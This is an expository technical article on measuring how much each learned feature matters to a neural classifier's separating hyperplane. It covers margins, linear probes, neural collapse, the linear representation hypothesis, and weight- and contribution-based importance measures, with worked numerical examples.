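# How much each feature matters to the hyperplane a neural classifier uses to separate two classes

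## Features, latent space and the separating hyperplane

A neural classifier is a neural network that sorts inputs into classes, such as spam and ordinary mail. Textbooks usually describe its work in two steps. The network turns the input into a set of features, then separates the positive examples from the negative ones with a hyperplane, a flat surface in the space of those features. How much each feature matters to the separation depends on what "feature" and "matters" mean, and people use both words in several senses.

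### From the input to a score

A network receives its input as a list of numbers, x. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI ID a Cat?* uses a picture of 50 by 50 grey pixels, or 2,500 numbers, so each such picture is a point in a 2,500-dimensional space. The network passes this list through a series of layers, each made of units (or neurons). A unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. A common choice is the rectifier, or ReLU, which replaces a negative total with zero and leaves a positive one unchanged. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next.

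The output of a unit is its activation. The activations of one layer together form a vector h, and the space that has those activations as its coordinates is the layer's latent space. Each input becomes one point in it. Every layer has a latent space of its own, but the last one before the output has a special role, because there the network only has to compute a score

w·h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

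and take its sign. A positive score means the positive class and a negative score the negative class. The vector w is the weight vector and b is again a bias. Training fixes both, while h changes with every input.

A network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to show all of this. Let the hidden units compute h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, 2x₂), and let the last layer have w = (3, 4) and b = −5. The input x = (1, 2) then becomes the latent point h = (3, 4), and its score is 3·3 + 4·4 − 5 = 20, so the input belongs to the positive class. (That h and w have the same entries here is only a convenience, which keeps the arithmetic short.)

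### The hyperplane and the margin

The score is zero at the points where 3h₁ + 4h₂ = 5. In two dimensions these points form a straight line, and in three they would form a plane. In general, the points h with w·h + b = 0 form a hyperplane, a flat set with one dimension fewer than the space around it. The hyperplane divides the latent space into two regions, one per class, so it is also the classifier's decision boundary, where the predicted class changes.

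The weight vector w is perpendicular to this hyperplane, as Adams shows in the Princeton lecture notes *Classifying by Maximizing the Margin*. For any two points p and q on the hyperplane, w·p and w·q both equal −b, so w·(p − q) = 0. This means w is perpendicular to the line through p and q.

The distance from an example to the boundary follows from that. The shortest way from h to the hyperplane runs along w, so one can write h as its nearest boundary point p plus r steps of length one in the direction of w:

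h = p + r·w/||w||

Here ||w|| is the length of w, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Taking the dot product of both sides with w gives w·h = w·p + r||w||. Since w·p = −b, this rearranges to r = (w·h + b)/||w||. The sign of r tells the side, and its size is the margin:

margin = |w·h + b| / ||w||

In the example, ||w|| = √(9 + 16) = 5, so the margin is 20/5 = 4. Moving 4 units from (3, 4) in the direction opposite to the unit vector w/||w|| = (0.6, 0.8) leads to the nearest boundary point, which is also (0.6, 0.8). Its score is 1.8 + 3.2 − 5 = 0, so it lies on the boundary. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) uses the same step as the smallest change that brings an example to the point of switching class. Its formula, −(score/||w||²)·w, gives (−2.4, −3.2) here, a vector of length 4.

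The score and the margin are easy to confuse, partly because the literature often calls both "margin". Ng and Ma (2019), in *CS229 Lecture Notes*, call the score multiplied by the true label (+1 or −1) the functional margin, and the signed distance the geometric margin. They also show that doubling w and b doubles every score but leaves the hyperplane and every distance to it unchanged. With w = (6, 8) and b = −10, the example scores 40 and its margin is still 4. The classes do not change either, but any probability that the network derives from the score does. Before the doubling, the point (1.2, 0.6) has a score of 1, which the usual logistic function turns into a probability of 73%; after the doubling, the same point gets 88%. The size of a score therefore depends on both the example and the length of w.

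A rectifier never outputs a negative number, so the margin formula may measure the distance to a boundary point that the network cannot produce. In its study of image classifiers, *Decision boundaries and convex hulls in the feature space* (2022) treats zero as a lower bound of the latent space when it looks for the nearest boundary point. For example, the latent point (3, 0) has a score of 4 and, by the formula, a margin of 0.8, but the boundary point at that distance is (2.52, −0.64), which no input can produce. The nearest boundary point without a negative coordinate is (5/3, 0), at a distance of about 1.33. The problem does not arise for h = (3, 4), because both coordinates of its nearest boundary point, (0.6, 0.8), are positive.

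### More than two classes

A classifier with several classes has a weight vector and a bias for each, computes one score per class, and picks the highest. The boundary between classes i and j lies where their scores are equal, w_i·h + b_i = w_j·h + b_j. Moving everything to one side gives

(w_i − w_j)·h + (b_i − b_j) = 0

which is again a hyperplane, with weight vector w_i − w_j. *Meta Dropout* (2019) draws its pictures of two-class boundaries this way: the horizontal position of each example is its projection onto w_i − w_j, scaled to length one.

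Suppose the classes are cat, dog and fox, with these parameters:

| Class | Weight vector | Bias | Score at h = (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (4, 4) | −2 | 26 |
| Dog | (1, 0) | 3 | 6 |
| Fox | (−8, −5) | 40 | −4 |

The difference in weights between cat and dog is (3, 4), with bias −5, which gives the hyperplane from before, at distance 4. The difference between cat and fox is (12, 9), with bias −42. The gap in scores is wider for fox, 30 against 20, but the distance is only 30/15 = 2, so fox has the nearest boundary despite having the lowest score. This is why Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, in the many-class case, divide each gap by ||w_i − w_j|| before they choose the smallest. *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector* (2023) uses such distances to detect inputs that differ in kind from the training data.

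Adding the same vector to the weight vectors of all three classes shifts every score at a given point by the same amount. The shift cancels in the subtraction, so no decision changes. A feature's weight for "cat" therefore has no fixed meaning on its own, and any measure of importance based on the weights has to use the differences between classes.

### Three places where a hyperplane occurs

Papers on neural networks mention hyperplanes at the hidden units, at the last layer, and in a classifier that a researcher adds afterwards.

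Every hidden unit with a rectifier has a hyperplane in the space of its own inputs. The unit's output is zero on one side and grows linearly on the other, as *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) describes. In the small network above, these hyperplanes are the lines x₁ + x₂ = 0 and x₂ = 0. They cut the input plane into four regions but do not separate the classes. Within each region, the whole network is a single linear function. The number of regions grows quickly as units are added, and ten units over two inputs can make up to 56. A unit in a deeper layer also has a flat hyperplane in the latent space before it, but that hyperplane is bent when traced back to the input. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) proves that it is flat only within each region that the earlier layers have cut out.

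At the last layer, the hyperplane w·h + b = 0 does separate the classes. It too is flat in its own latent space and usually not in the input space. In the example it consists of three straight pieces when one draws it in terms of x:

- 3x₁ + 11x₂ = 5 where both hidden units are active
- x₁ + x₂ = 5/3 where only h₁ is active
- x₂ = 5/8 where only h₂ is active

The pieces meet at (5/3, 0) and (−5/8, 5/8), where the boundary crosses the hidden units' own lines. Distances also differ between the two spaces. The latent point (3, 4) is 4 from the boundary, while the input (1, 2) that produced it is about 1.75 away. A margin is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which space it was measured in.

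The remaining kind of hyperplane comes from a probe, a simple classifier, usually linear, that is fitted to a trained network's activations to read off a property. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a probe to each layer they studied, without altering the network. Each probe had the form softmax(Wh + b), where softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities. Their probes predicted the network's own classes, but a probe can target any labelled property, such as whether a photograph was taken outdoors. A language model has a separate activation vector for each token (a word or piece of a word), so the linear probes in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) first combine these vectors into one and then take its dot product with a learned direction.

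The hyperplanes of the hidden units and the last layer are part of the network, so removing them changes what it computes. An investigator adds a probe's hyperplane separately, and the network computes the same thing without it. A probe's weights therefore mainly describe what can be read from the activations. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) stress in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that a probe measures whether a property is decodable, not how the output would change if one altered that property.

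Even at the last layer, and for the same two classes, a probe may not find the network's own hyperplane. For example, if (3, 4) is a positive example and (0, 0) is a negative one, the network's hyperplane separates them, but so does h₁ = 1, whose weight vector is (1, 0). A probe with this second hyperplane would give h₂ no weight, although the network gives h₂ the larger of its two weights. More examples would narrow the range of possible hyperplanes, but not always to a single one.

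### What people call a feature

Whether real networks work in terms of features at all is an empirical question. The word "feature" is also ambiguous, since it refers to at least four kinds of thing.

In statistics and in much of applied machine learning, a feature is an input variable, such as a pixel, a patient's age or the living area of a house. Ng and Ma instead call the raw input an attribute and reserve "feature" for quantities computed from it, such as the living area, its square and its cube. A cubic function of the attribute is then a linear function of the features. They note that other authors use these terms differently.

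Researchers who study the inside of networks often use "feature" to mean a single unit, that is, one coordinate of h. This is convenient because each unit has its own weight in w. But many units respond strongly to several unrelated concepts, so the weight on such a unit applies to a mixture of them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, discusses this as polysemanticity.

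A feature can instead be a direction in latent space, which involves many units. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) distinguishes the feature vector, which is the direction, from the feature activation, a number for how strongly the feature is present in a given input. Whether features are defined as units or directions can reverse a conclusion about their importance. In the example, both units have sizeable weights. But a feature with the direction (4, −3) would not matter to the hyperplane, because that direction is at right angles to w. Moving along it from (3, 4) to (7, 1) leaves the score at 20.

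Finally, a feature can be an entry in a learned dictionary, such as one from a sparse autoencoder. This is a model trained to rewrite an activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The dictionary usually has more directions than the space has dimensions, so the same point can be described in more than one way. For example, if the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), then h = (3, 4) is either three times the first entry plus four times the second, or five times the third.

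Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, trace the ambiguity of the word "feature" to the difference between a vehicle and its content. The vehicle is the thing inside the network, such as a direction, and the content is the property of the input that the vehicle represents, such as a curve or a positive sentiment. For questions about a hyperplane, the workable definition combines the two, so a feature is a property of the input that the network represents as a coordinate or a direction in latent space.

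Researchers disagree about how much to build into the definition of a feature. Barez and colleagues require that a feature both predict a concept and causally affect the model's behaviour with respect to it. Joshi and colleagues call any subspace of the latent space a feature and leave its meaning to further evidence. The looser definition suits the study of importance better, because the stricter one rules out features that the network represents but never uses, and it is worth finding out whether such features exist.

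With the terms in place, "how important is this feature?" can mean any of five questions:

1. How large is the weight that the hyperplane gives to the feature, or the part of an example's score that comes from it?
2. How strongly does the feature's value go together with the class across the data?
3. How far would the feature alone have to move to carry an example to the decision boundary?
4. How much do the classifier's answers change when somebody removes the feature from the activations?
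5. Does the rest of the network use the feature, or can only a probe read it?

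## Do networks really learn features and then separate them?

The usual description of a classifier, with features first and a hyperplane second, contains four separate claims:

1. The last decision boundary is flat in the last latent space.
2. The earlier layers rearrange the inputs so that a flat boundary can separate the classes.
3. The activation of a unit shows how strongly a feature is present.
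4. Features are directions in latent space.

The evidence for these claims differs a lot from one to the next, though people tend to accept or reject them together. A measure of feature importance does not need all of them to be true.

### The last boundary

The classifier's boundary is flat in the last latent space by construction. This also holds for a network with random weights, so flatness is not evidence that the coordinates of h mean anything.

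The first claim depends on the last step being linear. Oursland (2025), in *Neural Networks Learn Distance Metrics*, built networks whose last layer computes a weighted distance from h to a learned point for each class. Suppose class A has its point at (0, 0) with weight 1 on both coordinates, and class B has its point at (3, 0) with weight 2 on both. The two distances are equal where h₁² + h₂² = 4(h₁ − 3)² + 4h₂², which simplifies to (h₁ − 4)² + h₂² = 4. This boundary is a circle, so it has no single weight vector that would show how much each feature matters. Such layers are rare, however, and the first claim is true for ordinary classifiers.

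### Making the classes separable

The standard example of why a network needs earlier layers is XOR ("exclusive or"), where an input belongs to the positive class if exactly one of two numbers is 1. No hyperplane separates the classes in the original space. A separating hyperplane would need b < 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b < 0 for the negative points (0, 0) and (1, 1), and w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0 for the positive ones. Adding the first pair gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0, but adding the second pair gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, a contradiction.

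With the product x₁x₂ as a third feature, the problem disappears:

| x₁ | x₂ | x₁x₂ | Class | x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ − ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Negative | −½ |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Positive | ½ |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Positive | ½ |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Negative | −½ |

A rectifier can supply this product. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, point out that max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) computes the logical "and" of two inputs that are 0 or 1, which equals their product. A network with the hidden units h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) therefore solves XOR with the score h₁ − 2h₂ − ½. The hidden units map both positive inputs to the same latent point, (1, 0), and the negative ones to (0, 0) and (2, 1). Neither x₁ nor x₂ alone predicts the class, since half of the cases are positive whichever value it has.

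XOR shows that layers can make classes separable, but not that trained networks do this. Alain and Bengio tested this with probes on ResNet-50, which sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. They placed one probe at the input and one after each of the network's 16 blocks of layers. The probes' error on held-out photographs was 99% at the input, 94% after the first block, 51% after the thirteenth and 31% after the last. It rose only once, from 76% to 77%.

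Part of this fall in error may come from the later probes having more inputs, which makes their task easier. To keep the probes small, Alain and Bengio averaged each channel (a grid of units that respond to the same pattern in different places) over the whole image. This left 256 numbers per photograph after the first blocks and 2,048 after the last ones. But the error also fell between blocks with the same number of channels, for example from 77% to 51% across the six blocks with 1,024, so the number of inputs does not explain the whole fall.

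The training objective does not require any of this, since it acts directly only on the output. The share of information about the class that a linear classifier can use increases with depth, but a layer cannot add information that its input lacks. This increase can happen without any learning. In a small network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that untrained layers with random weights reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2%, mostly at the first rectifier.

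Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, looked at the other end of training. They trained 480 networks on seven image collections and kept going after the networks classified practically all training images correctly. They found four tendencies, which they call neural collapse:

- The activations of all training examples of a class shrink towards the mean of the class.
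- The class means, taken relative to the overall mean, become equally long and move as far apart as possible, at equal angles.
- The weight vector of each class becomes proportional to its class mean.
- The network ends up choosing the class whose mean is nearest to h.

With two classes, this determines the hyperplane completely. It crosses the line segment between the two means at its midpoint and at a right angle. If the means are (3, 4) and (0, 0), the weight vector is proportional to (3, 4) and the hyperplane is 3h₁ + 4h₂ = 12.5.

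Full collapse would make feature importance much simpler, because each feature's weight would be proportional to the difference between its averages in the two classes. Ranking features by weight or by that difference would then give the same order. Papyan and colleagues explain this using a 1990 result by Webb and Lowe. For fixed activations and a squared-error loss, the best weights are the centred class means multiplied by the inverse of a covariance matrix, which records how the activations vary together. Once the means are evenly spread and activations don't vary within a class, this multiplication only rescales the means. Until then, it can change the order of the features.

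It is less clear how close ordinary classifiers come to this state. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) confirms the original finding but reports that collapse fails on test data for a ResNet18 network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Papyan and colleagues found that the extra training raised test accuracy by a median of only 0.35 percentage points across 21 combinations of network and data, and lowered it in three of them. Theorists have since worked on the causes, and *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026) cites a 2025 paper whose title claims a proof for wide networks with weight decay (a penalty on large weights).

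For language models, separability often peaks well before the last layer. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) collect studies in which probes for sentiment, political perspective or truthfulness worked best in the middle layers, in one case at layer 15 of 28. They consider the reason an open problem. One difference from the image experiments is that Alain and Bengio's probes predicted the classes the network itself had to output, whereas a language model has to output the next token. Sentiment may therefore be useful in earlier layers without staying easy to read in the last one. The claim that layers make classes separable is safest for the classes the network was trained on.

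### Activation as strength or as distance

Oursland (2024), in *Neural Networks Use Distance Metrics*, argues that a unit measures how far an input is from the unit's own hyperplane, that this hyperplane passes through typical examples of whatever the unit represents, and that a small activation means a close match. Most people instead read a unit as a detector, where a large activation means that the feature is clearly present and zero means that it is absent.

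Geometrically, a unit's total before the rectifier is the signed distance from the input to its hyperplane, times ||w||. Oursland adds a statistical interpretation. If the data have mean μ and variance λ along a direction v of length one, then |v·(x − μ)|/√λ is the Mahalanobis distance along that direction, which is the distance from the mean in standard deviations. In one dimension, with μ = 5 and λ = 4, the point x = 9 is 2 standard deviations from the mean. A unit with w = ½ and b = −5/2, followed by an absolute value, computes this distance.

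But one can rewrite any unit this way by choosing any point on its hyperplane as μ and setting λ = 1/||w||². The formula does not show that μ is a typical example of anything, so Oursland needed an experiment to show that.

He trained networks with one hidden layer on MNIST, 20 times each with the rectifier and with the absolute value as the activation function. He then altered the totals of the hidden units just before that function and measured accuracy on the training images. Multiplying or capping the totals was his way of disturbing strength, and shifting them was his way of disturbing distance. Some of the results:

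| Change to the hidden units | Accuracy, rectifier | Accuracy, absolute value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.33% | 99.99% |
| Multiplied by 10 | 98.33% | 99.99% |
| Multiplied by 0.1 | 98.10% | 99.98% |
| Multiplied by 0.01 | 75.33% | 94.76% |
| Capped at 50% of the maximum | 98.14% | 99.60% |
| Capped at 10% of the maximum | 87.56% | 71.05% |
| Shifted up by 10% of the range | 96.31% | 81.40% |
| Shifted up by 25% of the range | 81.60% | 23.43% |

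Oursland concludes that the networks rely mainly on distance. The multiplication test does not support this, because it would give much the same result either way. Multiplying all hidden activations by a positive number s turns each class score into s(w·h) + b, so only the biases can make the order of the scores change. In the earlier classifier for cats, dogs and foxes, multiplying h = (3, 4) by 10 gives scores of 278, 33 and −400, and cat still scores highest. Dividing by 10 gives 0.8, 3.3 and 35.6, and fox scores highest because the biases now determine the order. The biases may also explain the drop in accuracy when the activations are scaled to one hundredth of their normal size.

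Shifting is not a clean test either, because it moves every unit's threshold at once, so many units become active on inputs to which they did not respond before. That would make a network of strength detectors perform worse too. The capping result is more informative, since it suggests that the networks make little use of differences among the highest activations, but the same would be true of detectors that work like switches. Oursland concedes that the softmax step may hide the effect of scaling, and that he cannot rule out the strength interpretation until someone defines it precisely.

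Oursland's follow-up experiment had mixed results. He built MNIST networks whose output layer had to mark the correct class with either a large value or a small one. With rectifiers, the large-value version failed; the paper gives its test accuracy as 56% in one place and 47% in another. The small-value version reached 96% in the main results, about the same as an ordinary network. With absolute values, the large-value version did as well as an ordinary network, at 96%, and the small-value version fell to 92%. In the failed rectifier network, a third of the output units never responded to any input. This known problem with rectifiers could explain the failure without any preference for distance.

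These are small networks trained on handwritten digits, which form fairly tidy clusters, so they are weak evidence about large models. A larger experiment probably wouldn't settle the question either. In *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models*, Oursland (2025) notes that the computation is the same under both readings and only its meaning differs. He says his main result there, which concerns how training distributes its corrections among the competing outputs, holds under either reading.

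The choice still matters for feature importance because it determines what zero means. In the two-unit example with w = (3, 4), the first unit contributes 3·3 = 9 to the score at h = (3, 4), relative to an activation of zero. This 9 is the effect of the feature's presence if zero means the feature is absent, but the effect of a mismatch if zero means a perfect match. In the second case, setting the unit to zero would make the feature as strong as possible instead of removing it.

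### Features as directions

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that features are directions. Lee and colleagues trace its popularity to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, and found 11 new papers that used the term in 2023 and 447 in 2025. They distinguish a strong version, in which all features that a network uses are directions, from a weak version, in which some are.

The strong version is very likely false. The survey's counterexamples include days of the week, which the language models GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange in a circle. Other studies found numbers arranged on a spiral and positions in a sequence arranged in concentric layers.

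A hyperplane can still separate some groups of points on a circle. If the seven days are evenly spaced around it, a straight line can separate Saturday and Sunday from the rest because they are neighbours, but no line can separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other four days. So the direction for "weekend" could have a well-defined weight in a classifier, even though "day of the week" is not a direction.

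The weak version has plenty of support. Researchers have found directions for gender, sentiment, latitude and longitude, and the Golden Gate Bridge, among others. But it is hard to refute, because its defenders can always say that a feature without a direction was not one of the "some". Whether a feature has a direction can also depend on how one describes it. In a network trained on games of Othello, linear probes for black and white stones were right only 62–75% of the time, while probes for "my stone" and "your stone" reached 99%. This is another case of XOR, because a stone is black if it belongs to the player to move and Black is to move, or if it belongs to the opponent and White is to move. A network that represents ownership and turn as two coordinates has enough information to determine the colour, but no hyperplane in those two coordinates separates black from white.

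Lee and colleagues therefore propose asking two questions about one feature at a time, for a stated model, layer and set of data. The first is whether the feature is linearly represented, meaning that some W and b make the average error of W·h + b in predicting the feature small enough. The second is whether the model uses that representation, meaning that changing it produces the corresponding change in the output. An accurate probe is evidence only that the feature is linearly represented.

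The answer can differ even between similar features. In two language models in the survey, the relation between a country and its capital was linear, but the relation between a company and its chief executive was not. The linear relations were those whose terms often occur together in the training data.

Adler and colleagues propose describing features as codes instead. A feature's code is a set of units that all of its inputs feed into. In their example, the feature "x₃ and x₆" has units 4 and 10 as its code, and each unit computes the "and" separately. They found such codes in small networks, most with a single hidden layer, trained to compute logical formulas. This description is compatible with treating features as directions. When codes overlap little, their activation vectors are nearly at right angles, and one can still ask how much weight the hyperplane gives to each.

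### Why separability proves little

Much of the evidence for directions comes from accurate probes, but high accuracy is easy to get when there are many dimensions. Take d + 1 points in a d-dimensional space that do not all lie on one hyperplane, and label each point +1 or −1 in any way. A hyperplane separates the two classes if its w and b make w·h + b equal the label at every point h. This gives d + 1 linear equations in d + 1 unknowns (the d weights and the bias), which have a solution because the points do not all lie on one hyperplane. So a hyperplane can separate these points under any labelling, including a meaningless one.

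In the plane, a line can separate any two-class labelling of three points that are not on one line. With the four corners of a square, a line can separate 14 of the 16 possible labellings, all except XOR and its reverse. Real latent spaces have many more dimensions. If an image model represents each photograph with 768 activations, and 769 photographs are in general position, some hyperplane separates those whose file names have an even number of letters from the others.

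Testing the probe on new examples removes the crudest form of this problem, since a hyperplane fitted to random labels does no better than chance on photographs it has not seen. It helps less with language, because words recur and a probe can memorise them. To test a probe trained to predict parts of speech, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, train a second probe of the same kind on a control task, in which each word has a random tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs. The network cannot have learned these tags, so any success must come from the probe. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. A probe with 95% on the real task and 90% on the control task would have a selectivity of only 5 points, so one with 93% and 60%, a selectivity of 33 points, would be better evidence that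 the network had learned parts of speech, despite its lower accuracy.

A control task shows how much a probe can memorise, but not whether the network had to learn anything for the probe to succeed. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) argue in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that a linear probe can read almost any smooth property of the input from a wide enough network with random weights, even on new examples. In their simulation, about 100 random units were enough to recover two hidden variables almost perfectly.

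They propose also predicting the activations from the property, to measure how much of the variation in the activations it explains. Suppose the activations h have two components, h₁, which is the property itself, and h₂, which is unrelated to it and has ten times the standard deviation. A probe can predict the property perfectly from h₁, but the property explains only 1/(1 + 100), or about 1%, of the variance in h.

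The two tests gave quite different results on DINOv3, an image model trained without labels. A linear probe explained 88% of the variation in the positions of people and animals in computer-drawn scenes. With random weights in the same network, the probe explained 33%, or 66% after Kutluozen and colleagues tuned it. In the reverse test, the positions explained 18% of the variation in the trained network's activations and 2% in the random network's. Training had clearly raised both percentages, but most of the variation in the latent space reflected other things. In larger DINOv3 models, the probes were more accurate, but positions explained a smaller share of the variation in activations.

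Third, they tested whether a probe still worked when the drawing style changed. The correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for the trained network and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the random one, so the directions depended partly on the style.

The reverse test does not itself measure how much a property matters to a classifier. In the two-coordinate example, a hyperplane with weight vector (1, 0) would depend entirely on the property that explains 1% of the variation.

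### What a measure of importance needs

Each of the five questions about importance takes something different for granted:

| Measure | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Size of the weight or contribution | A flat boundary, and features that are coordinates or directions; for contributions, also a meaningful reference point |
| Statistical link with the class | Only a number for the feature in each example |
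| Distance to the boundary along the feature | A direction to move in; a flat boundary makes the calculation simple |
| Effect of removing the feature | That zero means absence if one sets the feature to zero, or that the feature is a direction if one projects it out |
| Use by the rest of the network | A representation of the feature that one can change, and not only read |

For all of them, it is enough that the feature being studied is a direction in the layer being studied, which the investigator has to check in each case. Separability doesn't need to grow from layer to layer, and not every feature needs to be a direction.

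## Importance as the size of a weight or of a contribution

The quickest ways to measure importance use w and b directly. One ranks the features by the size of their weights, and the other splits a single example's score into one part per feature. Both methods depend on choices that the hyperplane does not determine, namely the units of each feature and the point to compare an example with.

### Ranking features by weight

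The weight w_i is the change in score when feature i rises by one unit and the others stay the same. In the running example, with w = (3, 4) and b = −5, one unit of feature 1 adds 3 to the score and one unit of feature 2 adds 4. A negative weight can matter as much as a positive one, so rankings use |w_i| or w_i². Both give the same order but different proportions (3 to 4 for |w_i|, 9 to 16 for w_i²).

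Guyon, Weston and colleagues (2002), in *Gene Selection for Cancer Classification using Support Vector Machines*, give a reason for using the square. They ask how much J, the cost that training minimises, changes when one weight goes to zero. At the minimum the slope of J is zero, so the change depends mainly on its curvature:

ΔJ ≈ ½ · (∂²J/∂w_i²) · w_i²

The classifier is a support vector machine (SVM), which places the hyperplane to leave the widest possible gap between the classes. It does this by minimising J = ½||w||², under constraints that keep the training examples on the correct side. The second derivative of J with respect to each weight is 1, so the estimated change in J from removing weight w_i is ½w_i², or 4.5 for feature 1 and 8 for feature 2. This is only an estimate because the classifier may break the constraints once a weight is removed.

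Guyon and colleagues say that the same ranking, by w_i², holds for a classifier trained on squared error, but this is true only if all features have the same mean square. For this classifier, J is the sum of (w·h − y)² over the examples, where y is the label, and the formula gives w_i² times the sum of h_i². Their data met the condition because they subtracted each gene's mean and divided by its standard deviation before training.

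A ranking that estimates the effect of removing one feature at a time is a poor guide to removing thousands at once. Guyon and colleagues therefore use recursive feature elimination, in which they train the SVM, drop the feature with the smallest w_i², train again on the rest, and repeat. They tried it on measurements of 7,129 genes, with a training set of 38 patients who had one of two types of leukaemia. To save time, they dropped half of the remaining genes at each step.

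The SVM classified 85% of 34 test patients correctly with all the genes, and 100% with only the last 16 or the last 8. Guyon and colleagues compared this method with one that ranks each gene separately, by the difference between its class averages relative to its spread. An SVM using genes chosen that way classified at most 97% correctly, a difference of one patient. They put their confidence in the advantage at 84% based on errors, and at 99% based on how many patients a classifier would have to leave undecided to make no errors.

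The two methods chose very different genes. In lists of 16 genes or fewer, at most a quarter were the same. Guyon and colleagues warn that the features eliminated last are not necessarily the most relevant individually, and some features get a large weight only because they cancel noise in others.

A ranking by weight also depends on the training examples. In a second dataset, taken from colon tissue, the normal samples contained more muscle than the tumours, so a muscle gene could separate the two groups even if it had nothing to do with cancer. Such a gene came first when Guyon and colleagues trained on 31 samples, but when they trained on all 62, the highest muscle gene in the SVM's ranking was 41st.

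### Contributions and their reference point

A weight is the same for every example, but a contribution is not. The contribution of feature i to the score of an example h, relative to a reference point r, is

c_i = w_i(h_i − r_i)

The contributions add up to the score of h minus the score of r, so they always explain a difference in scores that depends on the choice of r.

Take four examples, two from each class. Their average is (1, 4), which favours neither class in the sense that each supplies half of the examples. The table gives the contributions of features 1 and 2, in that order, for three reference points:

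| Latent point | Class | Score | From zero | From the average (1, 4) | From the nearest boundary point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | Positive | 20 | 9 and 16 | 6 and 0 | 7.2 and 12.8 |
| (0, 11) | Positive | 39 | 0 and 44 | −3 and 28 | 14.0 and 25.0 |
| (1, 0) | Negative | −2 | 3 and 0 | 0 and −16 | −0.7 and −1.3 |
| (0, 1) | Negative | −1 | 0 and 4 | −3 and −12 | −0.4 and −0.6 |

For h = (3, 4), feature 2 accounts for most of the score relative to zero or to the boundary, but for none of it relative to the average. The classifier is the same in every column. The example has a typical amount of feature 2, so feature 2 cannot explain why the example's score is above the average of 14. It can still explain why the example is on the positive side of the boundary, because the boundary is far from typical examples.

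The boundary is the reference in Zhuang, Dvornek and colleagues (2019), in *Decision Explanation and Feature Importance for Invertible Networks*. They take the nearest boundary point, p, and define the importance of feature i for an example as |w_i(h_i − p_i)|. This seems a natural choice, since the score at p is zero and the contributions add up to exactly the score of h. But it has a consequence that is easy to miss. The step from p to h is the *DeepFool* step in reverse, (score/||w||²) · w, so each of its coordinates is proportional to its own weight. Multiplying by w_i once more gives

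|w_i(h_i − p_i)| = |score| · w_i²/||w||²

In the example, ||w||² is 25, so feature 1 gets 9/25 (36%) of every score and feature 2 gets 16/25 (64%), whatever the activations. For h = (3, 4), they get 7.2 and 12.8. For a linear classifier, then, this measure looks specific to each example but only scales the w_i² values, which Guyon and colleagues use to rank features, in proportion to the size of the score.

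This can give odd results. In the second row of the table, feature 1 is zero in the example (0, 11) but gets a contribution of 14.0, because it is 4.68 higher than at the reference point, the nearest boundary point (−4.68, 4.76). If feature 1 is the output of a rectifier, no input can produce that reference point, since a rectifier's output is never negative.

The same algebra weakens a piece of evidence in a companion paper on autism, *Invertible Network for Classification and Biomarker Selection for ASD* (Zhuang, Dvornek and colleagues, 2019). The paper presents the difference h_i − p_i as an "explanation" of the decision, and shows on simulated data that this difference can separate two classes even where the feature's own values overlap. For a linear classifier, h_i − p_i is the score times a constant, so it separates the classes whenever the score does. This holds for every feature with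 a nonzero weight, even a tiny one, so the separation is not evidence that the feature itself is informative.

When features are independent, using the average as the reference gives the same contributions as the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who produced it. To compute the Shapley value, one reveals an example's features one at a time, records how much each changes the expected score, and averages each feature's changes over all possible orders. Suppose the two features vary independently around their averages, and the example is (0, 11). Before either feature is revealed, the expected score is 14. If feature 1 comes first, the expected score falls to 11 and then rises to 39. If feature 2 comes first, it rises to 42 and then falls to 39. Feature 1 contributes −3 and feature 2 contributes 28 in either order. The order makes no difference for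 any linear classifier with independent features, because learning one feature doesn't change what to expect of the others, so each change is w_i(h_i − mean_i). When features are redundant, the changes depend on the order.

None of the three references is correct in general. Zero makes sense if zero activation means the feature is absent, which Oursland disputes by reading activations as distances. The average suits questions such as why an example scores higher than most. The nearest boundary point suits the question of why an example is positive and not negative, but using it replaces the example's own activations with the classifier's weights.

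### What a change of units does

Suppose we multiply feature 2 by 10 and divide its weight by 10. The example (3, 4) becomes (3, 40), the weight vector becomes (3, 0.4), and the score is still 9 + 16 − 5 = 20. Every other example's score also stays the same, so no decision changes. But the weight of feature 2 has dropped from 4, the larger of the two weights, to 0.4, the smaller.

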